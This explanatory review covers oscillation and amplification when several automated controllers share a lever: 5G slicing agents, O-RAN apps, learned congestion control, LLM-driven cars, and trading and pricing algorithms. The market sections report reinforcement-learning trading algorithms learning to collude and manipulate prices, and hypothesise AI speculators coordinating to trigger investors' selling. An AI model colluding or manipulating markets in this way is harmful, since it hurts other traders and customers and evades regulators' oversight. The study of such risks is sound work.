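Hashemi Natanzi and Tang interpret the renewed movement in the second load cycle as recurring instability. But the traffic changed during that cycle, so a system that settled at a different cap for each traffic level would also have moved again. A long run with constant traffic would distinguish a limit cycle from a response to the changing load.

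### Where the limit-cycle proof falls short

The proof starts from two best responses: the smallest first quota that meets the delay target for a given cap, and the largest cap that keeps utilization on target for a given quota. Under heavy load, each falls as the other rises. At a balance point, each is the best response to the other, and the gain g is the product of the magnitudes of the two slopes there.

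According to Proposition 1 of Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, if g exceeds 1 and both agents act on delayed data, the balance point is unstable and the system enters a limit cycle. The proposition also gives a minimum amplitude, equal to the step size times the loop delay, with the delay measured in action periods and rounded up. With steps of two blocks, a loop delay of about 7 seconds and an action every 5 seconds, the minimum is 2 × 2 = 4 blocks. Only one of the cap's five values in the second cycle reaches this minimum.

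Limits and fixed step sizes leave a finite number of possible states, so a system with deterministic rules must eventually repeat itself. The argument for the cycle fails to show that this repeating pattern contains more than one state. It relies on the balance point being unstable, but the system can come to rest at a different state, such as one where a quota or the cap has reached its limit.

For example, suppose the agents take turns, and each responds to the other's deviation from balance with one 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction, so that g = 2.25. If the cap is 2 blocks below balance, the quota moves to 3 above, the cap to 4.5 below and the quota to 6.75 above. Neither value reverses direction, because two decreasing responses in succession make an increasing one. If neither value can move more than 10 blocks from balance, the quota settles 10 above and the cap 10 below.

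The shared lever with different targets avoided oscillation for the same reason, since each agent's rise made the other fall. But if both values start above balance and both agents make their full response at once, both values jump below balance and then back above it. Delay can also make an agent overshoot. A proof of oscillation would still have to show that simultaneous responses or delay can reverse the motion before it reaches a limit when agents move only two blocks at a time. The real agents' rules could also reverse it, by letting one agent lower its quotas and the other raise the cap, but the proof does not analyse those rules.

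### What the arbiter did

The arbiter treats each intended action as a proposal and applies three checks:

- **Feasibility:** the quotas must not add up to more than the cap, the cap must not exceed the cell's 51 blocks, and the first quota must stay above a floor.
- **Dwell time:** a quantity cannot change again within 8 seconds of its last change.
- **Deadband:** a change must be at least one block.

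When proposals conflict, restoring a missed service target comes first, then throughput, then energy saving. If an agent's proposal fails a check, the arbiter reports to the agent which one.

The dwell time must exceed the loop delay so that an agent does not correct the same error twice. The loop delay is estimated at 7 seconds: 5 seconds between reports, about 1 second for measurement and a quarter of a second for enforcement, rounded up. Suppose the delay agent raises a quota at time 0 and acts again at 5 seconds. Its data do not yet show the full effect of the first increase, so it may request another that the slice doesn't need. The arbiter rejects this request because the dwell time has not passed. At 10 seconds the data include the first increase, and the agent can determine whether it was enough.

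In the experiment, however, the dwell time had little effect. Of the 548 proposals that the arbiter rejected, 537 failed the feasibility check and 11 failed the dwell-time check. None failed the deadband check, because every step was two blocks. Feasibility failures were so common because the quotas started at 22 and 18, which left only 8 blocks of slack below the cap of 48. Two steps by each agent used up that slack, and the system typically settled with quotas of 26 and 18 and a cap of 44. From then on, the delay agent could not raise a quota and the energy agent could not lower the cap.

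The arbiter therefore stopped the motion mostly by holding both agents at a limit. This protected the second slice, which missed its throughput target only 0.3% of the time. The first slice missed its delay target 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% with both agents and no arbiter. When Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran the settled values as fixed settings, the first slice missed its delay target 87.0% of the time. They tentatively attribute the six-point difference to the agents' continued activity, though the results overlap, with five runs of each. They propose letting an agent request a larger quota and a larger cap in a single proposal.

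Proposition 2 states that with a long enough dwell time the agents make only a finite number of changes and stop at a feasible setting. The proof has two gaps. First, delay depends on both the cap and the quotas, but the arbiter applies the 8-second dwell time to each quantity separately. The energy agent can therefore lower the cap one second before the delay agent raises a quota, when the delay agent's data does not yet show the lower cap.

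Second, the proof assumes that every admitted change improves the most important missed target and that the feasibility check rejects changes that would harm a more important one. That check only compares quotas with the cap and the floor; it does not test delay or throughput. The proof also assumes constant conditions, but noisy measurements or changing traffic could keep triggering changes within the remaining slack.

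### Conflicts between applications from different vendors

The experiment is part of wider research on open radio access networks, in which an operator can run control applications from several vendors. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that specifies these networks, distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts between applications. In a direct conflict, two applications change the same setting, such as transmit power.

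Researchers define the boundary between the other two types differently. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) classifies a conflict as indirect if the applications change different settings with an observable dependency between them. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) classifies it as indirect if one application's setting affects a result that another is responsible for. For example, one application tilts an antenna, which raises the dropped-call rate that another is meant to keep low. The quota and the cap in the 5G experiment are different settings with a known connection, so that conflict is indirect under either definition.

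In an implicit conflict, controllers interfere with each other through a connection that nobody has recorded. In a hypothetical example from Wadud and colleagues, one application moves phones from a crowded cell to its neighbours while another lowers the neighbours' transmit power to save energy, so the moved phones get a weak signal. As late as 2024, Yungaicela-Naula, Sharma and Scott-Hayward knew of no published example of an implicit conflict (*Misconfiguration in O-RAN*).

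Two applications that change the same setting may alternate, drift to a limit or cancel each other out, so the type of conflict doesn't determine how the network behaves.

Ping-pong handovers, in which a phone moves to a neighbouring cell and soon moves back, are a familiar symptom of oscillation in phone networks. Yungaicela-Naula and colleagues illustrate them with an existing dataset covering 19 base stations, of which they plot two. One application balances the load between cells and another tries to prevent dropped connections, and both affect when a phone changes cells. The plots show repeated ping-pong handovers while the load stays balanced and connection failures stay near zero, so each application appears successful on its own measure. No plot shows either application running alone, so it's unclear how many of these handovers the conflict caused.

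Brach del Prever and colleagues tested a direct conflict on Colosseum, a large radio emulator, with one base station and three phones. One application removed resource blocks from each slice to save energy, and another added blocks to raise throughput, in steps of three. The researchers first had both act every second, then had one act every 2 seconds and the other every 10. They state that two applications acting equally often can cause oscillation, while a much faster one prevails over a slower one.

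They then tried to predict the joint behaviour from tests of each application alone. Their method assumes that the latest command determines the state of the network, so it weights each application's usual allocations by how often that application acts. When the energy application acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6. They measured the error as the largest gap between the predicted and actual cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was between 0.08 and 0.17 for throughput. For the block allocation, it was 0.21 when both applications acted equally often and 0.45 when the energy application acted more often.

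The large error probably arises because each application adds or removes blocks instead of setting the allocation to a particular level. In 10 seconds, the fast energy application can remove 15 blocks while the other adds 3, so the allocation should keep falling until the energy application's own rules stop it. A weighted average of the applications' separate behaviours cannot describe this fall. Even an accurate prediction of the distribution wouldn't reveal oscillation, because a distribution shows how much time the allocation spends at each level but not the order, so an allocation that switches every second can have the same distribution as one that switches every ten minutes.

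Wadud and colleagues cite sandbox tests in which an energy-saving application and a throughput application, each harmless alone, halved throughput once their decisions began to oscillate. But intervening in every conflict can be wasteful. A later simulation in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) considered a coverage application that requests more transmit power and an energy application that requests less. Before intervening, the paper's method predicts the weakest signal in the cell half a second ahead and adds a margin for error based on past predictions.

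With a required signal strength of −95 dBm and a margin of 3.36 decibels, the method allows opposite requests of equal size if the signal is at least −91.64 dBm. Below −98.36 dBm, it reduces or blocks the requested cut in power. In between, it delays the cut until new data arrives or a maximum delay is reached. The method made 30% fewer unnecessary interventions than a fixed priority rule without using more energy. But it checks only whether the signal stays strong enough, so it can let a harmless alternation continue indefinitely.

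### Congestion control learned alone and together

Learned controllers also compete on the internet. A sender's congestion window is the most data it allows in transit at once. When several senders share a link, their combined traffic determines the length of the queue and therefore the delay for all of them. Some oscillation is normal. Cubic, a widely used conventional method, enlarges its window until the link drops a packet and then shrinks the window, so its sending rate rises and falls even when it has the link to itself.

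In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024), Liao, Tian and colleagues tested learned controllers whose objectives covered only one flow, which is the traffic from one sender to one receiver. One of these controllers, Aurora, was rewarded in training for high throughput, low delay and few lost packets. When several Aurora flows shared a link, one took nearly all the capacity. The flows settled at this unfair division rather than oscillating.

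A second controller, Vivace, learns while in use by trying slightly different sending rates. On a link with a round trip of 120 milliseconds, it adapted so slowly that three flows ended before reaching equal shares. When Liao and colleagues increased its step size, the flows quickly shared the link equally. But with a round trip of 12 milliseconds, the same step size made the flows so unstable that they hardly converged. Vivace makes one decision per round trip, so a shorter round trip makes it act more often without reducing the delay counted in decisions.

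Liao and colleagues trained their own controller, Astraea, with two to five flows running together. During training, a central program used data from every flow and rewarded high total throughput, equal shares and steady rates. In use, each flow runs a copy of the trained policy using only its own data.

The experiment used three flows that started 40 seconds apart on a 100 Mbit/s link with a 30-millisecond round trip, and was repeated ten times. The table shows how long the flows took to come within 10% of their fair share after a flow started or stopped, and how much a new flow's rate varied after reaching that range.

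| Controller | Time to reach fair share | Later variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Astraea | 0.41 s | 2.1 Mbit/s |
| Orca | 1.50 s | 5.5 Mbit/s |
| Vivace | 3.44 s | 6.0 Mbit/s |

Orca combines a learned policy with Cubic. Its developers did not include fairness in its reward and relied on Cubic to provide it.

The delay on a link doesn't indicate how the flows divide its capacity, just as the speed of the shared shaft didn't indicate how the two motors divided the load. But each Astraea flow also responds to its own throughput, and it tolerates more delay when its throughput is low. At the same delay, flows with high throughput slow down and flows with low throughput speed up until their shares are equal.

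Astraea's results depend on all the flows using the same policy. Liao and colleagues warn that if each computer kept training its own copy, the copies would drift apart and the sharing could become unpredictable. Astraea therefore shows what joint training can achieve, but it does not solve the problem for controllers that different companies train separately.

### Independent tests of learned controllers

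In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) tested the published versions of these controllers on an emulated network, in 404 hours of experiments with 6,270 flows. They ran each experiment at least five times. The results below are for a 100 Mbit/s link. A medium buffer can hold as much data as it takes to fill the path, and a large buffer can hold four times as much.

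| Flows | Conditions | Did the rates settle? | Division of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Orca | 80 ms round trip, medium buffer | No, the windows kept oscillating | Unequal |
| Orca, then Cubic | 100 ms, large buffer | No, the rates kept approaching and diverging | Periodically near equal |
| Two Sage | 80 ms, medium buffer | Yes, but slowly | Equal |
| Four Astraea | 20 ms | Yes, quickly | Not always equal |
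| Four Astraea | 200 ms, beyond the training range | Yes, quickly | Very unequal |

The Orca and Cubic pair comes closest to a lasting oscillation between separately developed controllers. If Cubic starts first, it fills the large buffer, and Orca never observes the link's capacity or its minimum delay. Orca then gets almost no bandwidth, and the swings don't occur. Mazilu and colleagues think the swings arise because Orca still adjusts its window by Cubic's rules between its own decisions, but they did not test this explanation.

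Sage's developers trained it on recordings of conventional controllers. It was usually stable within its training range, but outside that range its rate oscillated and it converged slowly. Outside Astraea's training range, the flows still settled quickly, but the first one kept most of the capacity. Astraea would have passed a test that measured only how steady the rates were.

Mazilu and colleagues also question the near-perfect sharing in Astraea's original tests. The configuration files published by its developers turn on fair queueing, which makes the link serve each flow in turn. The flows would then not compete freely for a single queue, and much of the equality could come from the link rather than the controllers. Mazilu and colleagues cannot be sure that this setting was active in the published experiments. In their own tests without fair queueing, Astraea still shared the link well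 within its training range.

### Language models as congestion controllers

In simulations in *CCA Reimagined* (Qin, Wang and Shangguan, 2026), a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, set the congestion window. A limited version called the model only when delay was high and let NewReno, an older relative of Cubic, control the window the rest of the time. It waited at least two seconds between calls so that the effect of one change could appear in the data before the next. The instructions allowed increases, but in this version the model only halved the window or left it unchanged.

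When three senders used the limited version, their rates oscillated for the full 120 seconds with no sign of converging, although their long-run averages were close. NewReno kept raising each window until delay or packet loss led to a sharp cut. The two-second wait was many times longer than a round trip but did not stop the swings. It applied only to a sender's own calls to the model, and NewReno and the other two senders kept changing the traffic during the wait.

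A second version ran the model after a set number of confirmed packets, included lost packets in its input and let it enlarge the window more freely. Three copies started unevenly and then moved towards nearly equal, steady rates, so this oscillation decayed. Qin and colleagues changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change stabilized the senders.

When two of these senders shared a link with BBR, a conventional controller developed at Google, BBR dominated. The model could not reliably distinguish a competitor from a loss of link capacity using its data, because both raise delay and lower throughput. Reducing the window is the right response to lost capacity, but it yields bandwidth to a competitor if there is one. Qin and colleagues told the model to test for extra capacity when it seemed to be losing out. On two recorded patterns of changing capacity, this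 lowered the largest share from 66% to 50% and from 48% to 38%. In the first, the average round trip rose from 88.8 to 89.5 milliseconds.

### Language models driving in a circle

In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive round a 230-metre circular track at about 30 km/h. Stop-and-go waves appeared even though nothing blocked the road. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, repeated the experiment in simulation, with a copy of the language model GLM-4-Flash controlling each car. Each car has its own speed control, so the cars do not strictly share an actuator. They are coupled because the track has a fixed length, so any gap that one car opens leaves less room for the others.

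Every half second, each model received its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the last five seconds of data, and output a change in target speed. A separate safety program limited the resulting acceleration to prevent collisions. The waves continued throughout the 300-second runs, with a period of about 44 seconds. The cars averaged 5.4 metres per second, about 30% slower than a fleet that followed a standard driving formula.

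Qi and Guan tried to produce similar waves without language models. The table gives the standard deviation of the cars' speeds.

| Fleet | Spread of speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Language models, usual settings | 2.12 |
| Language models, least random setting | 1.97 |
| Standard formula | below 0.001 |
| Standard formula with random acceleration | 0.157 |
| Standard formula with random acceleration that persists for a time | 0.366 |
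| Standard formula with different parameters for each car | below 0.001 |
| Standard formula with a half-second delay | below 0.001 |
| A different driving formula, worst run | 0.035 |

When language models controlled two of the 22 cars on the ring, traffic flowed freely in all 3 runs. When they controlled four, traffic became congested in 3 of 10 runs; with five, in 6 of 11; and with six, in all 10. With only ten cars on the same road, traffic never became congested, however many cars the language models controlled.

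Qi and Guan attribute the waves to persistent differences between the models' decisions. In one case, three cars were travelling at the same speed, each about 5 metres behind the car ahead. Two models slowed their cars by 0.1 metres per second, while the third sped its car up by 0.5. In 107 of the 600 decision rounds in one full run, the models for at least two cars in similar situations made opposite speed changes. These differences closed some gaps, which made the cars behind brake hard and sent a wave backwards round the ring. The waves formed even though the models' written explanations regularly mentioned safe distances.

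The comparisons don't rule out overreaction, a more familiar cause of stop-and-go waves. When each driver overreacts to the car ahead, a small change in speed grows as it passes from car to car. Qi and Guan show that two other driving formulas do not behave this way under their conditions, but they do not measure how strongly the language models react to a given gap or closing speed. The waves were almost as large at the least random setting, as would be expected if the models overreact. In that case, random differences could start a wave and the models' reactions could keep it going.

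The test with random acceleration was also weaker than it looks, because random values that change every tenth of a second largely cancel out. Over half a second, they change a car's speed by only about 0.2 metres per second. More than a third of the language models' adjustments exceeded 0.5 metres per second, although some of these were responses to traffic rather than random variation. A fairer test would replace the models with a fixed rule that reproduces their average reactions and run it through the same safety program. If the waves remained, the cause would be how strongly the models react rather than how much they differ.

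## Trading and pricing algorithms: crashes, runaway prices and cycles

A market price is an actuator that many algorithms can move at once. On an exchange, the imbalance between total buy and sell orders moves the price. In an online shop where several sellers offer the same product, each sets its own price, but most customers choose the cheapest offer, so the sellers in effect share the lowest price.

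In most of the earlier examples, agents oscillated because they corrected errors too strongly. In a market, one algorithm's move often prompts others to move the same way. Suppose each round of selling triggers g times as much selling in the next round. If g is below 1, the rounds shrink and total 1/(1 − g) times the original sale, so a g of 0.8 turns one unit of selling into five. If g is above 1, the rounds grow until something stops them. In both cases the price keeps moving in one direction, so a cycle also requires something that reverses the price.

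### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and stock markets, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Their account begins with a mutual fund company that, to protect its shareholdings, set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

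High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers.

| New York time | What happened in E-mini contracts |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought about 3,300 contracts more than they sold, start selling; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
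| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes |

The regulators called the rapid passing of contracts between fast traders a "hot potato" effect. This effect mattered because the sell program set its pace according to trading volume, and a contract that changes hands ten times adds ten to the volume even if no buyer keeps it.

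The strength of this feedback depends on how many times each contract the program sells changes hands. Suppose that number is m in all, and other trading amounts to B contracts a minute. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, the volume is B + ms, and in the next minute it sells 0.09B + 0.09ms, so the loop's g is 0.09m. Sales settle at about 0.1B a minute if m is 1 and at 0.9B if m is 10. If m is above 11, they grow until the program runs out of contracts to sell.

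During the Flash Crash, contracts circulated among traders, but the price fell and recovered only once. The crash was therefore a single shock that feedback amplified rather than a limit cycle.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. The sell program can't be the whole explanation, because according to the regulators' figures it had sold about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its low, and it sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, while the price was rising. The difference was in the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market, which just before the halt had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

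In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. A rule that is harmless on an ordinary day, such as selling whatever exceeds a small inventory, can therefore add to a crash without any malfunction. Traders normally keep the E-mini price in line with the price of a fund that tracks the same index, but Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found that this link broke down about a minute before the crash.

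US prosecutors blamed the Flash Crash on Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London who placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the order data in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation, a large sale in an already nervous market.

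### A book priced at $23.7 million

In April 2011 two sellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, for more than a million dollars each. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, tracked the prices and described them in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. Later the same day, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

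| Date | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 9 April | $2,194,443 | $2,788,233 |
| 10 April | $2,783,493 | $3,536,676 |
| 18 April | $18,651,718 | $23,698,656 |
| 19 April | $106.23 | $134.97 |

Each rule makes sense alone. A seller that has the book gains by being slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy. It had better customer ratings, so some buyers might pay it more, and it could then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

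Multiplying the two factors gives 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, so each full round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, prices double every 2.9 days, and a book goes from $106 to $1.73 million in 41 days.

The prices could not cycle because each seller raised its price when the other did. Each round multiplied both prices by 1.2684. If this factor had been below 1, both prices would have fallen towards zero without oscillating. If it had been exactly 1, the sellers would have stayed at whatever prices they started with.

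A limit on either price would have ended the growth. If bordeebook had set itself a maximum of $200, profnath would have stopped at $199.66 and both prices would have stayed constant. Unlike the cap on the website's server agents, this one would not have produced a limit cycle, because the prices rose without oscillating.

The fall on 19 April suggests that a person noticed and reset profnath's price. Bordeebook's rule immediately lowered its own price to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times profnath's new price of $106.23. If both rules had kept running and someone had reset the price every two months, prices would have followed a repeating sawtooth.

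### Sellers that undercut and then reset

Under some pricing rules, sellers undercut each other until the price is low, then one resets its price to a high level and the undercutting starts again. Francis Edgeworth described such price cycles in the nineteenth century, and Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that they can be an equilibrium between two far-sighted sellers who take turns setting prices.

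Suppose two sellers take turns setting their prices for a product that costs each of them $10, and in each turn one customer buys from the cheaper seller. Each seller sets its price $1 below the other's, unless that would be less than $12, in which case it raises its price to $20. The prices they set run 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 12, and then 20 again.

At high prices, undercutting is the best immediate response, since a seller gives up $1 of its margin and takes the whole sale. Near the bottom, undercutting earns little. A seller that faces a price of $12 could cut to $11 and earn $1. If it instead raises its price to $20, it loses this sale, but its rival can then charge $19 and earn $9 on the next one. One turn later, the first seller earns $8 by charging $18.

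Each seller would rather the other raised its price first, because the one that waits still makes the sale at $12 and then gets the best price of the cycle. In Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium, the sellers choose at random when to raise the price, so the time spent at the lowest price varies.

With the fixed rule, this is a stable limit cycle. Wherever the price starts between $12 and $20, it joins the same cycle within nine moves, and the two limits determine the size of the swing. The switch from undercutting to resetting provides the nonlinearity. If each seller undercuts by only 50 cents, the cycle takes 17 moves instead of 9, but the price still swings between $12 and $20, and the average price customers pay rises slightly, from $15.11 to $15.53.

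### Evidence from Amazon and from petrol stations

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) found this pattern among independent sellers on Amazon, many of whom use software that reacts automatically to competitors' prices. It reports that simple undercutting rules intensify competition and push prices down. Some sellers respond with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to get competitors to raise theirs. The competitors' software often follows because its rule is to stay just below the lowest rival, and the undercutting starts again from the higher price.

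Commercial repricing tools let a seller schedule the price reset for the night, when few customers are buying and a temporarily high price costs little. A scheduled reset makes the pattern a forced oscillation rather than a limit cycle. If the resets come at the same hour regardless of price, changing the schedule will change the period. But if they come whenever the price falls to a particular level, the lower limit in the sellers' rules sets the timing.

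Petrol stations followed the same pattern before they used pricing software. In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos studied 15 years of prices from every station in Perth, Australia. The largest chain, BP, experimented with the timing of price rises until its competitors followed. The stations came to raise prices every Thursday and then cut them by about 2 cents a litre each day. Their margins grew as the pattern became regular.

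### Algorithms that learn to cycle

Musolff's sellers chose their strategies, whereas Timo Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) tested whether algorithms could find such a cycle by themselves. Two Q-learning programs took turns setting a price in a simulated market. Each received its rival's current price as input and learned from its own profits which response earned the most. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate or undercut.

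When Klein gave the programs only a few prices to choose from, they often settled on a constant price well above the competitive level. As he allowed more prices, they increasingly ended up in cycles, gradually undercutting each other and then raising the price sharply. A likely reason is that when prices are closely spaced, a tiny price cut wins the whole market, so a constant high price is harder to sustain.

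Klein's programs experimented less and less during each run. By the end, they had nearly stopped and their policies had settled, but the price kept cycling. Learning had therefore produced an oscillation that persisted when the programs used their settled policies.

The algorithms learned slowly. Klein ran each simulation for 500,000 turns, which would take 57 years at one price change an hour. Sellers could train their algorithms in simulation first, but then each algorithm would have learned against a simulated rival rather than the real one.

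### Whether a reset is a form of collusion

Economists disagree about what price cycles mean for customers. Some see a cycle as a prolonged price war with pauses, in which sellers undercut each other without any agreement and customers pay less than they would if the price stayed at the top. Others see the reset, when one seller raises its price again, as an invitation to collude that a competitor accepts by raising its own price.

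Both readings fit the example with two sellers. The average customer pays $15.11, well above the $10 cost and well below $20. Musolff and Klein lean towards collusion because prices end up higher than under ordinary competition. Evidence from Perth also supports collusion, since BP used its price changes to teach competitors when to raise theirs.

In the example, banning either resets or undercutting would end the oscillation. Banning resets would leave the price at the $12 limit, about $3 below the average customers pay now, while banning undercutting would leave it at $20, about $5 above that average. A regulator therefore can't tell which ban is better from price steadiness alone.

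In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, reports that trading algorithms trained by reinforcement learning in simulated markets found ways to collude and even to manipulate prices, which can make it harder for others to trade. In the accompanying slides, Goldstein (2026) points out that regulators detect human collusion by looking for explicit communication or shared intent. Algorithms may collude without either.

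### Simulated advisers that sell together

In October 1987, investors held $60 billion to $90 billion of US shares under portfolio insurance, a strategy that used a formula to sell shares as prices fell. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, asks whether AI financial advisers could recreate this kind of selling. His agents each manage a client's portfolio of 20 US stocks and cash. The simulation uses real returns from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks. Every day, each agent checks its client's risk and trades, and the combined orders move prices.

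An agent's trades depend on its views about which stocks will do well and on automatic risk rules. Agents built on the same language model partly share their views. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which reduces their holdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve their holdings once the client's portfolio is more than 15% below its peak, and restore them once it has recovered half of that loss. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price moves, which increases trading at those times.

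Kohli measures tail liquidation, defined as the fall in the market that the agents cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% with the largest share, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the effect.

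The risk rules sell the whole market, and they all respond to the same measure of volatility at the same time. Shared models did not drive this selling. An agent usually funds its purchase of one stock by selling another, so agents that share a model crowd into the same stocks without selling the whole market.

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular language models instead of one dominant model | No measurable change |
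| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on the agents' share of daily trading | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% |
| Spread trades, a trading limit and different settings together | −63% |

The trading limit takes effect when the agents' combined orders exceed 20% of a day's normal volume, and then caps them at 10%. Used alone, it was active on 14.6% of days. Combined with spread trades and different settings, it was active on 0.7% of days, because the agents rarely sold enough to trigger it. The combination had no measurable cost for clients.

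Which measure works best depends on the rule that triggers the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail liquidation by 65%, and spreading trades cut it by 19%. When every agent had the loss rule instead, spreading trades cut tail liquidation by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference. Clients with different mixes of shares and cash reach a 15% loss at different times, so their thresholds are already spread out.

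A model's mistake moves the market more when more agents share the model. A false pessimistic signal lowered the market by 1.05% when it went to a provider serving 80% of agents, compared with 0.19% when it went to one of ten equal providers.

Kohli also derives the amplification factor 1/(1 − g) for a simplified market in which price changes are proportional to sales. In the full simulation, each additional sale moves prices less, so g falls as selling grows and no runaway develops. The feedback appears to be weak, since adding an estimate of g to a forecast of tail liquidation did not make it more accurate. Most of the damage may therefore come from agents reacting together to the same outside shock, with little further selling in response to their own sales. However, the estimate covers only how sales respond to the previous day's return, so it could miss a slower response through volatility.

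These results all come from simulations, and they concern amplification rather than oscillation. The agents sell in a crisis and buy back as it passes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was 8.58 percentage points deeper than without them. With the combined measures, it was 2.52 points deeper. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early, and the market's lowest point was slightly higher than without them.

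The agents are fixed rules, not language models, and no other traders anticipate what they will do, which could matter. Goldstein and his colleague Winston Wei Dou have studied speculators who exploit investors that buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), AI speculators with better information could coordinate to manipulate such investors. They would profit by triggering the kind of selling that Kohli's risk rules produce.

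### Central bank warnings and actual use

The Bank of England, which had been monitoring this risk, is now planning for it. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*), but he named herding as a possible future risk.

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. But she warned in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. She asked whether markets need guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading when faulty models cause a meltdown. In Project Logos, the Bank of England, the Bank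 for International Settlements and Germany's central bank are putting AI agents into a simulated market to find out which design choices lead to herding.

Hall returned to the subject in a speech on 11 November 2026, listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches* page as "Principals and Agents". *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Buyers also disappeared during the Flash Crash.

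Few firms have yet given agents broad autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey of financial firms by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026), professional traders say they expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and human relationships matter.

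Those traders work for large institutions, and small investors may be adopting trading agents faster. The US brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The number of accounts doesn't measure how much money the agents control, which determines their effect on prices.

### What trading halts and price bands do

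A trading halt stops everyone from moving the price. In the Flash Crash, the exchange's system stopped E-mini trading for five seconds because it detected that the next trades could set off a chain of automatic sell orders. During the halt, fast traders could not pass contracts to each other, and slower buyers had time to place orders.

US exchanges halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they stop trading for the rest of the day. A halt doesn't change the algorithms' rules, so a program with 40,000 contracts left to sell still has them to sell when trading resumes. Orders that build up during the pause can also arrive together, much as the error a controller integrates while its actuator is saturated still affects its output afterwards.

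A price band limits how far a price can move. After 2010, US regulators introduced a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. For large stocks, trades can't normally take place more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The average follows the price, so a stock that fell steadily by 4% every five minutes would lose 15% in 20 minutes without reaching the edge.

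Evidence on trading halts from real markets is mixed. The price recovered after the five-second halt in 2010, but nobody knows what would have happened without it. On 24 August 2015, Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Many were funds that hold baskets of shares, and pauses in those shares made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

China had a worse experience with circuit breakers in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then withdrew the system. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues explain how this can happen in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). As the price approaches the limit, investors sell early because they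 fear they will be unable to sell later, and their sales make the halt more likely.

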